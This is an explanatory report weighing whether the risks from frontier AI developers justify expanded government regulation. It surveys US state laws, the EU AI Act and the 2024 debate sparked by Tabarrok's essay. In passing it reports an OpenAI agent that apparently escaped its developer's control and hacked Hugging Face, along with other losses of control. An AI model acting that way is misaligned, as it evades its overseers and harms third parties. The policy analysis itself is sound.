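# Do the risks posed by AI companies justify more government regulation?

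## The step from risk to regulation

Governments regulate medicines, aircraft and banks in large part because those industries can hurt people who never agreed to run the risk. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many researchers, lawmakers and voters have come to see the companies building the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in the same way. They usually argue that government should regulate these companies more because they put the public at risk. Some critics reply that the risk is small. Others agree that the companies pose a risk but still reject the argument, because governments fail too, and badly run regulation might leave people no safer.

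### Frontier developers and the risks they pose

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, summarising a contract and tutoring a child. Lawmakers need a measurable way to decide which models to regulate, and many use the amount of computing power used in training. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies to models trained using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the Act's heavier duties apply only to developers whose revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

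Computing power is a crude measure of risk, as even people who want strong oversight admit. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) conceded that it only approximates a model's capabilities, which in turn only approximate the danger it poses. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, feared that a threshold tied to computing power would eventually cover routine work while missing smaller models that reached worrying abilities through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

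Misuse risk is the risk that people will use AI to do serious harm. Mythos, a model that Anthropic released to a restricted set of users in April 2026, illustrates this risk. It could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. A software company can repair such a flaw once it learns of it, but a criminal who learns of it first can break into the machines that run the software.

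Misalignment risk is the risk that an AI system acts against people's intentions or interests, which can happen without anyone intending harm. In July 2026 an AI agent (a system that carries out long computer tasks on its own) got out of OpenAI's control and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). By October the European Union's commissioner for digital technology was also citing losses of control at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

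The remedy depends on whether a person told the AI to do harm. Hacking is already a crime, and the police can arrest a hacker who used an AI model. When an agent hacks unasked, a law can deter only the people who built it or let it run. California's frontier law, SB 53, covers both cases. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists among the scenarios a model that helps someone make a biological weapon and a model that evades its developer's control.

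### What "regulation" can mean

Brookings' *Why do we have government regulations, and how can we improve them?* defines regulation broadly, as government applying laws that impose specific requirements on private behaviour and back them with penalties. In this report, "expanded regulation" means only legal duties or official powers that are aimed at AI developers and go beyond the general law that already binds every company. The possible measures range, very roughly, from light to heavy.

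Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. Ordinary liability law already applies to AI companies, as it does to other businesses. It requires no prior permission or inspectors, and when it works, it does so because companies would rather be careful than pay. Its reach is uncertain. Anderljung and Korinek thought that holding a company liable for recklessly releasing a model would probably take new legislation, and new liability written for AI developers would count as expanded regulation.

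A transparency rule requires companies to publish safety plans, disclose test results or report incidents, but not to get permission before releasing a product. SB 53 is mostly a transparency rule, and an official analysis for the California Assembly called it a "very light-touch approach". It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. In New York the limit will be 72 hours, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes. Companies write their own frameworks, but New York makes what were voluntary promises enforceable. Its attorney general may seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one if a large developer fails to follow its framework. The RAISE Act gives injured people no new right to sue, so transparency and liability rules are separate tools. The Carnegie Endowment found state lawmakers moving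 towards transparency rules and away from liability rules after the fight over SB 1047.

Outside audits add a check by someone other than the company. Illinois will require them of the largest developers under SB 315, along with incident reports and whistleblower protections, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027*. Lawmakers in California and New York both included mandatory outside evaluation in drafts of their laws but later removed it, according to CSIS. A proposed successor to the New York law would introduce independent audits by state-licensed auditors and might limit the computing resources that AI companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

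Licensing forbids an activity or a release until an official body approves it. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration keeps a new medicine off the market until the manufacturer has submitted trial results and the agency judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. Licensing moves the burden of proof to the company, which must show that its model is safe enough before releasing it. Under the lighter measures, a company may release a model unless someone can show that it broke a rule. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS. The EU's present powers lie between audit and licence. The European Commission can evaluate a model and restrict access to it (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), but a company does not have to wait for the Commission's approval before release.

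The most interventionist option is public ownership, in which the state builds or owns the AI systems itself. No American or European law comes close to taking over a frontier developer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law calls for a public computing cluster, but this would add public machines without taking any from a company.

The ordering is rough because a measure's scope matters as well as its severity. Even an outright ban can be narrow. On 2 December 2026, the EU began to apply a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* reports fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but the ban leaves most AI development alone. A licence for every large training run would burden the industry far more.

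A case for one of these measures is not automatically a case for another. If the problem is that companies withhold worrying test results, a disclosure rule addresses it directly, and a licence may be excessive. If a single release could do irreversible damage, disclosure might only warn people of the harm, and the case would have to be for a power to stop the release. The same fact can even support one measure and count against another. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) backs mandated transparency on the ground that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Polls tend not to distinguish between these measures. In an October 2026 survey that the National Law Review cites, 66% of registered voters wanted more AI regulation, a figure that could include people who want incident reports and people who want a ban.

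The United States ends 2026 without a comprehensive federal AI law, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. California's law has applied since January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. In the EU, the AI Act binds providers of general-purpose models, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models, require corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). These rules already expand regulation and are very new, so anyone asking for "more" at the end of 2026 is asking for regulation beyond them.

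### Market failure and government failure

Economists' standard account of when regulation makes sense starts with externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who are not party to a transaction. Brookings gives the textbook case of a factory that dumps chemical waste into a river and harms a fishery downstream. The fishery bears a cost that neither the factory nor its customers had any reason to count. A hospital is in a similar position when an AI developer sells access to a model and a customer uses it to attack the hospital's computers.

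An externality is one source of market failure, in which each party's sensible private choices leave people worse off than some feasible alternative would. Another source is open access to a shared resource, such as a fishery where every crew has reason to catch as much as it can before the others do, until no fish are left. AI companies may face a similar problem. Anderljung and Korinek argued that the high cost of building a model gives its developer a strong incentive to release it widely, even without adequate safeguards, and that competitive pressure will grow as more companies join in. Each company might prefer that they all test for longer, but still sensibly refuse to be the only one that waits.

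The word "feasible" in that definition rules out comparing a real market with an imaginary perfect government. Government failure is a public intervention that misses its aim or does more harm than good because of officials' incentives, knowledge or powers. With AI, officials may prefer a rule that looks firm to one that works. They may also know too little. Anderljung and Korinek, who want a regulator, say that industry has far more technical expertise than the regulator would. Officials may also lack the authority or the staff. When the EU's new powers began, the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people, by Stan's count.

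Regulatory capture is the government failure raised most often in arguments about AI. It occurs when regulation is bent to serve the regulated firms or another organised interest, and it doesn't require bribery. If a safety licence costs tens of millions of dollars, the largest developers can afford it and a new competitor can't, so the largest developers may come to favour the licence. Anderljung and Korinek anticipated this problem and proposed offsetting it with subsidies for smaller companies and the use of antitrust law.

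A market failure shows that people could in principle do better, but not that a government would. Similarly, regulatory blunders elsewhere do not show that leaving AI companies alone is safe.

### The inference written out

In its common form the argument has a single premise:

1. AI companies endanger the public.
2. Therefore, government should have more power over AI.

The premise is about companies, the conclusion is about government, and nothing connects them. Compare "the patient is ill, therefore the patient should take medicine". People nod at this because they silently add that a medicine exists for this illness, that the pharmacist will hand over the right one and that the side effects are milder than the disease. Often all of that is true. It is still what carries the argument, and someone who doubts it is not denying that the patient is ill. With its own additions made explicit,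 the argument about AI looks more like this:

1. AI companies endanger the public.
2. Existing law and the companies' own care will leave in place some danger that people could avoid.
3. A particular measure would reduce that danger, in the hands of the officials who would actually carry it out.
4. The measure would do more good than harm, and would do better than any lighter one.
5. Therefore, government should adopt that measure.

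The short version leaves out premises 2, 3 and 4, which the five questions below turn into a test. The longer version also has a narrower conclusion, supporting one named measure rather than "more power over AI". A careful person could apply the longer argument separately to incident reporting, audits and licensing, and accept it for only one of them.

Serious advocates of regulation do try to justify the step from risk to regulation. Anderljung and Korinek wrote that the chance of dangerous capabilities in the next generation of models was "high enough to warrant their targeted regulation", which, taken alone, goes directly from risk to regulation. But they also claim that self-regulation is very unlikely to protect people sufficiently, that no existing federal power was designed to stop a dangerous release, that outside scrutiny would make risk assessments more rigorous, and that the burden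 would fall on a handful of rich companies. These claims are about incentives, statutes and costs, and any of them could be false even if the danger is as large as they feared. Their complaint that an apartment building gets more public oversight than a frontier model is weaker, because it helps only if the oversight of apartment buildings is about right, which a critic of building rules would dispute.

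The size of the danger matters to premise 4 because the worse the possible harm, the more cost a measure can impose and still be worth having. If the harm is a catastrophe, even a modest reduction in its probability could justify a lot of expense. But even a large danger doesn't justify a measure that doesn't work. An advocate may argue that with stakes this high some measure must pass the test, and perhaps one does, but the advocate still has to identify it.

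People who argue about this tend to confuse three claims. The first is that the risk is unreal because the models are weaker or easier to control than the warnings suggest. This denies premise 1, and events like the attack on Hugging Face count against it. The second is that regulation would be bad. This is a prediction about what governments would do with particular powers, and it needs evidence just as the case for regulation does. The third, the one at issue from here on, is that the risk alone does not settle whether to regulate. It is weaker than the other two and compatible with a wide range of political views. Someone can hold it, be badly frightened of AI and still favour licensing, provided they have reasons for premises 2 to 4. Someone who points out this gap in the argument can seem to doubt the danger, and each new incident then looks like a refutation of something they never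 said. Maxwell Tabarrok, whose 2024 essay started a dispute on this point, granted that AI is risky but argued that government control would make it riskier.

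## The 2024 dispute over whether AI regulation is unsafe

Tabarrok posted his essay in April 2024 on his blog, Maximum Progress, and it appeared the same day on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, two discussion sites where many regulars think AI might kill everyone. Most readers there already believed the companies were dangerous, so they argued about government. Their exchange therefore bears directly on whether the risk by itself supports regulation.

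### Tabarrok's argument

People who worry about AI safety tend to want the government in charge of AI. Tabarrok (2024) argued against this in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, starting with officials' incentives. He described a government as thousands of people who pursue their own interests and are only loosely constrained to serve anyone else's.

Elected politicians will neglect harm that falls abroad or after the next election. Existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin, is almost entirely harm of this kind, because most of the people it threatens live in other countries or have yet to be born and can't vote out a minister who ignores them. Tabarrok saw the same neglect in public debt, which governments leave to later taxpayers, and in climate policy, where they spend billions subsidising fossil fuels instead of taxing carbon.

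Governments also compete militarily, and a law that slows OpenAI doesn't stop an army from buying AI. Tabarrok pointed to autonomous drones already used in Ukraine and Israel and to the US military's contracts with Palantir and Anduril. He expected governments to want AI for policing and propaganda too. If a law restricts software companies and hospitals but not the army, the most harmful uses of AI advance relative to the useful ones, even though AI as a whole develops more slowly. He thought this had happened with nuclear technology, which governments regulated strictly while they built weapons with it.

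Tabarrok expected that when officials do protect someone at home, it would be a small group with good lobbyists, such as copyright holders or drivers' unions. Everyone else is then worse off, usually by too little for each person to notice. At a congressional hearing on AI in 2023, one senator asked about royalties for local news media and another about royalties for the country singer Garth Brooks.

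He didn't view the companies favorably either. He granted that AI development has large externalities and that competition may push it too fast. But he wrote that anyone who wants the government to fix this must give "a reason to believe that governments can reliably improve the incentives" of private firms, and he found it hard to find one.

An obvious answer is that safety advocates exist to change what governments do by default. Tabarrok replied that officials can turn even a very successful campaign to other ends. He cited the history of American environmental review, which he thinks now obstructs clean energy, and an exchange during the 2023 testimony of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Senator Blumenthal quoted Altman's own warning to him, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and then suggested that Altman had been thinking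 of jobs.

Tabarrok's essay said that no government would consider regulating misalignment risk, but California's SB 53 has since covered it. Whether or not the law works, officials' incentives didn't prevent them from passing it.

### Two claims of different strength

In consecutive sentences, Tabarrok made the modest claim that "noticing that AI companies put the world at risk is not enough" to support more government involvement, and the much bolder claim that government involvement would probably make the most dangerous parts of AI worse.

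The modest claim needs very little support. It holds if a government can fail to reduce a real danger, and examples are easy to find. For instance, Tabarrok wrote in another forum comment that economists have known for centuries that farm subsidies are wasteful, yet almost every country pays them because a small, politically active group benefits. In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, Stout (2026) wrote that AI is of course risky, as are electricity and teenage drivers, but that the hard part is finding where the risk lies and whether a proposed fix addresses it there.

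The bolder claim is a forecast, so it needs much more support: a particular measure, a picture of what would happen without it, and an explanation of how the measure would leave people in greater danger. Bad incentives alone don't provide that explanation. An official who doesn't care about extinction has no reason to prevent it or to cause it, so the natural prediction is a useless law rather than a harmful one. To argue that regulation would be harmful, Tabarrok relied on the military race and on the way people with other aims exploit fear of AI.

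The military argument drew good replies. David Mathers, answering Tabarrok on the EA Forum, denied that the "amount of government" is a single quantity that can be raised or lowered. A government can leave OpenAI alone and still spend heavily on military AI, so the prospect of military AI is no reason to leave OpenAI alone. Mathers added that commercial laboratories do much of the basic science, so slowing them would also slow the army, whatever the government intended. On LessWrong, the commenter quetzal_rainbow asked how an absence of regulation was supposed to keep governments out of AI. Tabarrok's relative speed-up requires armed forces that can make progress without the commercial laboratories, and he gave little reason to expect that.

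An EA Forum commenter called tlevin argued that the essay supports only the claim that governments will regulate AI badly "by default", whereas its title implies that pushing for particular rules does harm. Tabarrok answered that specific campaigns backfire too, because they spread fear that others then use to justify nonsensical policies. In reply, tlevin agreed that some rules backfire but considered the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol and ozone-depleting gases successes. To predict that AI rules will go wrong, one would have to show that the failures outnumber the successes or resemble AI more closely. Neither Tabarrok nor tlevin made that comparison, and both relied on hand-picked examples.

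Tabarrok made his plainest concession to another commenter, Mjreard, who cited Germany's investment in solar power research in the early 2000s. Mjreard thought this research had done the climate enormous good, even though German energy policy as a whole was poor. The people who pushed for the research didn't have to support the rest of the policy, and their alternative was the same poor policy without the research. AI advocates may face a similar choice, between a clumsy law and a clumsy law with one good clause. Tabarrok replied, "Yes that's fair," though he still thought that specific advocacy carried risks.

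Two of the replies also offered some direct evidence about officials. Mathers noted that President Biden's commerce secretary had just appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, to a senior post at the government's AI safety institute, which is hard to explain if officials care only about lobbyists and the next election. Oliver Sourbut, who worked at the institute's British counterpart, said his colleagues were studying both misuse and misalignment. He also called the situation "contingent and precious", which suggests it might not last.

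### Whether doing nothing is worse

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, responded impatiently in a comment under the essay, telling Tabarrok that advocates of regulation already knew about government failure. He said they were arguing that regulation "often sucks or misfires", but that leaving artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, unregulated would be even more dangerous.

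Kokotajlo wrote that, given a megaphone, he would not use it to call for more AI regulation in general. At minimum, he wanted companies to meet two reporting requirements. They would have to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret AGI project. They would also have to publish the goals and limits each AI is supposed to have, and their reasons for believing it has them, so that outsiders could see when those reasons were weak. The safety frameworks that SB 53 now requires are a step toward this. The most he proposed was a single United Nations project to conduct all AGI research, with member countries voting on each major training run.

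He also worried about regulatory capture more than a reader of Tabarrok's essay would expect. He recalled calling it the most likely outcome, and he feared that rules based on testing and mitigation would spare the big companies that most needed restraint. A simple pause appealed to him partly because it gives lobbyists less to influence.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to the form of Kokotajlo's argument. He distrusts any argument that justifies a terrible measure by saying the alternative is even more doomed, and he cited a line from Scott Garrabrant, another researcher: "If you think everything is doomed, you should try not to mess anything up." On this reasoning, if the pessimist is right, humanity probably loses whatever anyone does. The pessimist's choices therefore matter mostly if the pessimist is wrong, and then a drastic measure could itself be the disaster. Ngo was worried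 about a totalitarian state, and about a government that takes charge of AI and proves worse than the companies at keeping it aligned with human interests.

People who agree about what a policy would do can still disagree about whether to support it. Suppose a drastic policy would halve the risk of an AI catastrophe but add a 6% chance of catastrophic tyranny. Someone who estimates the current AI risk at 80% would expect the total risk to fall to about 46% and would support the policy. Someone who estimates it at 10% would expect the total to rise to 11% and would oppose it. Ngo wrote that people with roughly those two estimates had been natural allies until recently, and that strong regulation might end the alliance.

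Garrabrant's maxim is less convincing than Ngo's worry about tyranny. It assumes that nothing much helps if the pessimist is right, but Kokotajlo's position was that regulation might. He compared regulating to operating on a patient who will probably die otherwise. He also asked Ngo which actual proposals risked tyranny. The question matters because a public report on a model's abilities would do little to help anyone build a police state. Ngo's objection is strong against Kokotajlo's maximum proposal, a single world project with a monopoly on AGI, but has almost no force against his minimum proposal.

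The calculation should also include the chance of tyranny without regulation. One commenter, Rudi C, called extinction preferable to a stagnant totalitarian state. Wei Dai, who said he had arguably lived under totalitarianism, replied that AGI makes such a state more likely, which was partly why he supported a pause.

Seth Herd came closest to a middle position. He said many LessWrong readers thought the situation so desperate that any change was worth the gamble. He disagreed, and thought Tabarrok might be right that regulation would make things worse, especially if it changed who was leading the race to AGI. But he found a list of ways governments are "bad and dumb" too vague to settle the matter, and he wanted someone to work through the likely results of actual rules. He also said very few people in government had understood the argument for extinction risk. Officials have children and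 grandchildren, so their indifference to a danger they had never considered was weak evidence of how they would treat one they believed in. Tabarrok could reply that officials understand public debt and still increase it, although nobody expects debt to threaten their grandchildren's lives.

### Whether firms look further ahead

Somebody has to look after the long term, even if governments are as short-sighted as Tabarrok thought. A commenter called cousin_it asked him why anyone should trust firms that think only about next quarter's profit to deal with existential risk, if governments ignore it because they think only about their borders and terms of office.

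Tabarrok answered that firms are better than governments at counting future costs, because the value of an asset today depends on what it will earn later. He gave the example of a farmer about to retire, who has reason to preserve his soil even though he won't need it again, because wearing it out would lower the price he gets for the farm. A politician nearing a term limit has nothing comparable to sell. But cousin_it objected that if politicians followed only their own interests, they would sell themselves to the highest bidder and democracy would be pointless. In cousin_it's view, people vote for representatives who share their concerns, and those concerns extend past the next election.

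The farmer's case is sound as far as it goes. A buyer pays for the profits she expects, with a discount for having to wait:

price today = π₁/(1 + r) + π₂/(1 + r)² + π₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here π₁ is the profit expected in the first year, π₂ in the second and so on, and r is the yearly return she could earn elsewhere. Worn-out soil lowers the later profits and therefore the farm's price today, so the farmer loses money straight away. But the sum contains only the owner's profits, so the price doesn't reflect externalities, such as pesticide that drifts onto a neighbour's land, unless the neighbour can sue or the state can impose a fine.

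Shareholders also can't lose more than their shares are worth. For example, a company worth $1 trillion might expect to earn $20 billion from releasing a model. If the release had a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would bankrupt the company and cost everyone else $50 trillion, the public's expected loss would be $500 billion. The shareholders' expected loss would be $10 billion, half their expected gain. An investor who cared only about the share price would want the company to release the model.

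In the extreme case of extinction, nobody would be left to buy the company's shares or make it pay for the harm. The owners would die too, which gives them a personal reason to be careful, but the stock market does not strengthen that reason. Their personal reason also gets weaker if they think a rival will build the dangerous model anyway.

Tabarrok's reply does hold for harms that also hurt the company. A developer whose model leaks customers' files will lose contracts, and its shares may fall the same day. He claimed little more than that. In the same comment, he called firms' incentives "very misaligned in important ways" and said the question was whether government could improve them.

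### The last protector

Many advocates of regulation think that once firms have a reason to ignore the harm, only government is left to protect people from it. With this argument, they try to supply some of the reasoning missing from the claim that risk alone justifies regulation.

A skydiver accepts the danger of the jump, but the patients of a hospital whose computers an AI agent has broken into never consented to the risk, and nobody can move out of range of a global catastrophe. The people who impose these risks also profit from them. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who led an international scientific report on AI safety, compares AI companies to fossil fuel companies and to the makers of drugs like thalidomide, which found it profitable to ignore harms that fell on everyone. He doesn't think developers need bad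 intentions to act this way. He argues that when the size of a risk is so uncertain, they can easily convince themselves that they will find a solution in time.

Competition keeps a conscientious company from fixing the problem alone, so someone has to hold every company to the same rules. Someone also has to decide how much danger to strangers to accept for faster medical research or cheaper software, and engineers have no special standing to make that decision. The government can impose rules on every company, and the people at risk can vote its leaders out.

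*What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, by Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, describes in more detail what markets lack. Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Freedman runs Fathom, which published the essay. They say governments have a technical deficit, because the companies hold most of the knowledge about AI. They also say companies have a democratic deficit, because they choose values for everyone else when they decide whose data to train on and which risks to accept, yet answer only to shareholders.

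Private bodies can help with the technical deficit, but Hadfield and Freedman think addressing the democratic deficit requires the state. A government can act on a public decision, while a private standards body represents its members. A mandatory minimum standard also protects careful developers from being undercut by careless competitors, who need not adopt voluntary standards. The state decides who pays when an AI system hurts someone. It can also license the outsiders who check on developers and revoke the licences of those who do it badly.

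They draw on the history of other industries. American railways agreed among themselves on standard time zones and track gauges. FINRA, a private body that regulates stockbrokers, works under a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The organisations that ran the internet's technical systems coordinated them well but had no way to deal with harmful content. These cases fit the idea that self-regulation works when every firm gains by joining in, as railways did because a line with the wrong gauge lost traffic. It struggles when the harm falls on outsiders, because a firm such as an AI developer may lose nothing by skipping a safety test.

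They favour a system in which the government would set the outcomes it wants, on biological risk or child safety for instance, and license competing private verifiers to test whether models meet them. Under a bill introduced in Ohio, a court would presume that a developer that had submitted to such verification had taken reasonable care, though an injured person could try to prove otherwise. The system depends on public authority, but officials would not have to approve every model.

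### "Only government can" and "government will"

Even if all of this is true, the public could still go unprotected. Where only government is in a position to protect people, it still needs adequate means to do so and has to use them.

Some of the people who most want governments to act have complained that governments don't. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* is an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. They wrote that as of August 2025 governments had yet to mount anything close to a serious response. They kept meeting policymakers in Washington who assumed that the companies had AI under control, and people in the industry who assumed that regulation would solve the problem. The EU has since begun to enforce its AI Act, so the complaint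 is less true than it was, but the existence of governments that could protect people had clearly not been enough to ensure that they did.

The claim that the state answers to everyone is also too broad, because an elected government answers only to its own voters. A family in Lagos has no vote in California, where a frontier developer might train the model that endangers it, and future generations have no vote anywhere. Tabarrok's complaint about borders and elections applies here too, and it weakens the last-protector argument on global catastrophe, where that argument seems at first to be strongest. It matters much less for an attack on an American hospital, whose patients can vote. A state can also bind only the firms within its legal reach, and it can endanger the people it protects. Bengio, who supports regulation, warns that governments could use advanced AI to oppress their own citizens.

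### Courts, insurers, customers and employees

Anyone who argues for government regulation by eliminating the alternatives has to explain why courts, insurers, customers and employees can't do enough.

Courts complicate the claim that only public authority can protect people, because they are part of the state. Hadfield and Freedman point out that negligence law already demands reasonable care, and that plaintiffs are already suing AI developers over chatbots' part in self-harm. They also insist that liability rules, "like all law, are an exercise of public authority". If courts count as public authority, the claim is nearly true, but it doesn't support expanding that authority, because people can already go to court. If "public authority" means a regulator with new powers, its advocates have to show where courts fall short, which isn't difficult for some harms. A court usually acts after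 the injury, needs a plaintiff who can trace the injury to the defendant, and can't collect more than the defendant owns. These limits may be tolerable when a chatbot gives one person bad advice, but they are much worse when a model has helped someone start an epidemic.

Insurers can act before anything goes wrong by charging careless developers more. Hadfield and Freedman reply that insurers can't price AI risk until the law makes clear who is liable. That is a fair argument for clearer liability rules, but it doesn't justify licensing. A deeper problem is that insurers have no loss records for pricing a catastrophe that has never happened.

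Customers can press AI companies to fix faults that affect them. A bank, for example, can demand an independent audit before it buys an AI system and switch suppliers after a scandal. But someone who buys access to a model to break into a stranger's computers has no reason to press the company to prevent that use.

Employees are often the first to learn of a problem, and they can refuse to work on a release, resign or warn the public. Kokotajlo said he left OpenAI partly because he was disillusioned with the sort of AI rules then under discussion. But a resignation doesn't stop a release unless somebody outside has the power to act on what the employee knows. Employees who speak up may also need legal protection. Illinois's new whistleblower protections, for example, strengthen a private check instead of replacing it with a state one.

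The last-protector argument is persuasive for harm that is sudden, falls on strangers and exceeds what any company could pay, because these protectors are weakest against it. The argument is much less persuasive for a faulty product that annoys its buyers, and using it to defend rules for AI in general stretches it.

### How rules might add to the danger

In making his bolder claim, Tabarrok described few ways a rule could make things worse. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn describes four, as short stories, in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*. Two of the stories feature an imaginary agency, the AI and ML Safety Administration.

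In one scenario, a safety researcher named Alice suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities that nobody has explored. Her manager takes her off the question. The safety team is now responsible for getting approval, and the agency won't approve the model because it is slightly worse than the previous version at recognising people with facial tattoos or piercings. Everyone knows the rules are out of date, since Congress passed them before a crucial technical development, but nobody has begun to change them.

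Another story follows a small team that wants computing power to research how AI models work internally. The agency turns the team down but approves huge requests from Lockheed Martin and Palantir, which have long-standing relationships with officials and fit the standard forms. One character says it is a mistake to expect an agency to pursue the goal politicians created it for, because it has procedures but no coherent goal.

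The other two stories are about whole economies. In one, the United States shuts down its AI companies after a hit film in which AI kills everyone. Researchers leave for other countries, and within four years the danger returns in places that are less concerned about safety and beyond American control. In the last story, a licensing law for large training runs outlaws every useful model that people could download and run themselves. Everyone then has to buy from a few very large companies, whose profits double and whose power soon exceeds the government's.

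1a3orn says the stories illustrate patterns, and some of them can't both happen. Still, 1a3orn strongly expects more than one of the patterns to appear if heavy regulation passes. Because the stories are fiction, they persuade only as far as they are plausible, but they are specific enough to be useful. Each depends on the power to approve models before release, ration computing power, ban development in one country, or require licenses above a threshold. If companies only had to report incidents, officials would have nothing to refuse, so most of the stories couldn't begin. Alice's could, in a milder form, if reports took up time she needed for research.

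John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, made a more sweeping case in a 2024 essay for a Stanford collection on AI and democracy. Stanford HAI's *The Digitalist Papers* gives the essay's thesis as "it is AI regulation, not AI, that threatens democracy". In the extracts reproduced in *Cochrane’s Law*, he argues that nobody has ever foreseen the social effects of a new technology, from movable type to Twitter, so governments should wait for experience of actual problems before regulating. He argues that acting on fear also does harm, and gives the examples of China's emperors, who banned ocean voyages in the 1430s because they feared social change, and Europe, which has kept out genetically modified food without, he says, any scientific evidence of harm. He adds that economists who studied the regulation of airlines and telephones found regulatory capture, with companies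 using the rules to keep out competitors. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law-journal article, also cites capture in arguing that the law should not chase technology, however fast it moves.

Cochrane's sharpest criticism is of a passage by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who wrote that disrupting complex social arrangements has unforeseen consequences and that society urgently needs to pay attention to them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy* quotes Cochrane's reply that if the consequences are unforeseen, regulators can't do anything about them either.

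He returned to the subject in 2026 on the Cato Institute podcast *AI Must We Act Now*, after hundreds of economists, researchers and industry figures had signed a statement about AI's economic effects. He said economics already has a procedure for deciding whether to regulate, which is to document a market failure, show how a rule could fix it, and consider how the regulators might fail. He thought the signatories had skipped the first step. He also feared that if officials had to approve chatbots before release, they would start by asking a chatbot who really won the 2020 election, and that safety approval would turn into censorship. He suspected that a company that asks for regulation after spending $100 billion on a model mainly wants protection from imitators.

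Cochrane's procedure is fair, and advocates of regulation could accept it. His challenge to name a market failure is harder to answer for jobs, the main subject of the statement, than for safety. For example, when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, it harmed a company that had no part in what OpenAI was doing. His fear of censorship is serious where officials judge what a chatbot tells people, but it has little to do with testing whether an agent breaks out of its controls. If nobody can foresee the effects of AI, then Cochrane's own prediction that "It's going to be great" is also in doubt, as are those of other optimists.

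Cochrane's advice to wait for experience also assumes that people will survive the early accidents and have time to respond. Bengio doubts there will be enough time, because laws and agencies take years or even decades to set up. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues for "radical efforts to preserve optionality", which means keeping the ability to act later without settling every rule now. That would address much of Cochrane's concern about premature rules, provided that officials could resist using their new powers.

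In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), Adam Thierer argues against public ownership of AI companies, a narrower target than the title suggests. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the public own half of each large AI company, and Trump administration officials had reportedly discussed taking stakes in firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Thierer calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and shareholdings or profit-sharing deals "soft". He objects to both because officials would have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserve support, when competition is how people find out what works.

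Thierer leaves room for holding AI companies accountable, and names broad-based taxes and "generally applicable regulations" as more sensible ways to deal with concerns about AI. Rules that apply to every business are not expanded regulation, so he may well oppose most of the measures that safety advocates want. But the dangers of the government owning shares in AI companies are not evidence against requiring those companies to report incidents.

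### The same gap on the other side

The critics' case has a bare form too:

1. Governments often fail.
2. Therefore, governments should leave AI companies alone.

Like the argument it opposes, this one moves from a defect in one institution to confidence in another, without comparing what they would do. To complete the argument, a critic of regulation has to show that a particular measure would leave people worse off than existing law and the companies' own care would. Tabarrok wrote that the default incentives of governments and companies are both imperfect. If so, imperfection alone is no reason to prefer one over the other.

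Officials who decide not to regulate have the same short horizons and face the same lobbyists as officials who regulate, so the absence of new rules is not a neutral starting point, though critics often treat it as one. Cochrane, for instance, begins from a presumption that markets work, which is reasonable where mistakes are small and people can correct them. If an organised industry can bend a regulation in its favour, it can also lobby to prevent one. Tabarrok's account of government therefore implies equally that governments will pass bad laws and fail to pass good ones.

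His demand that governments "reliably" improve companies' incentives is also too strict. A measure can be worth adopting if it works slightly more often than not and does little harm when it fails. People rely on companies' voluntary restraint without holding it to a higher standard.

Both sides also predict what a modest law will lead to. Supporters may hope that it will prepare the way for stronger ones, and Tabarrok feared that campaigns for sensible rules would help people proposing bad ones. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* considers whether a weak law could instead make legislators less willing to regulate further, because they feel they have already dealt with the problem. It concludes that the evidence doesn't show whether a weak law makes further regulation more or less likely, or whether it has any effect.

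## What a justification has to show

Anyone deciding whether to adopt a particular measure has to compare what companies and governments would actually do, and five questions set the comparison out:

1. Does the harm fall on people other than those who choose to run the risk?
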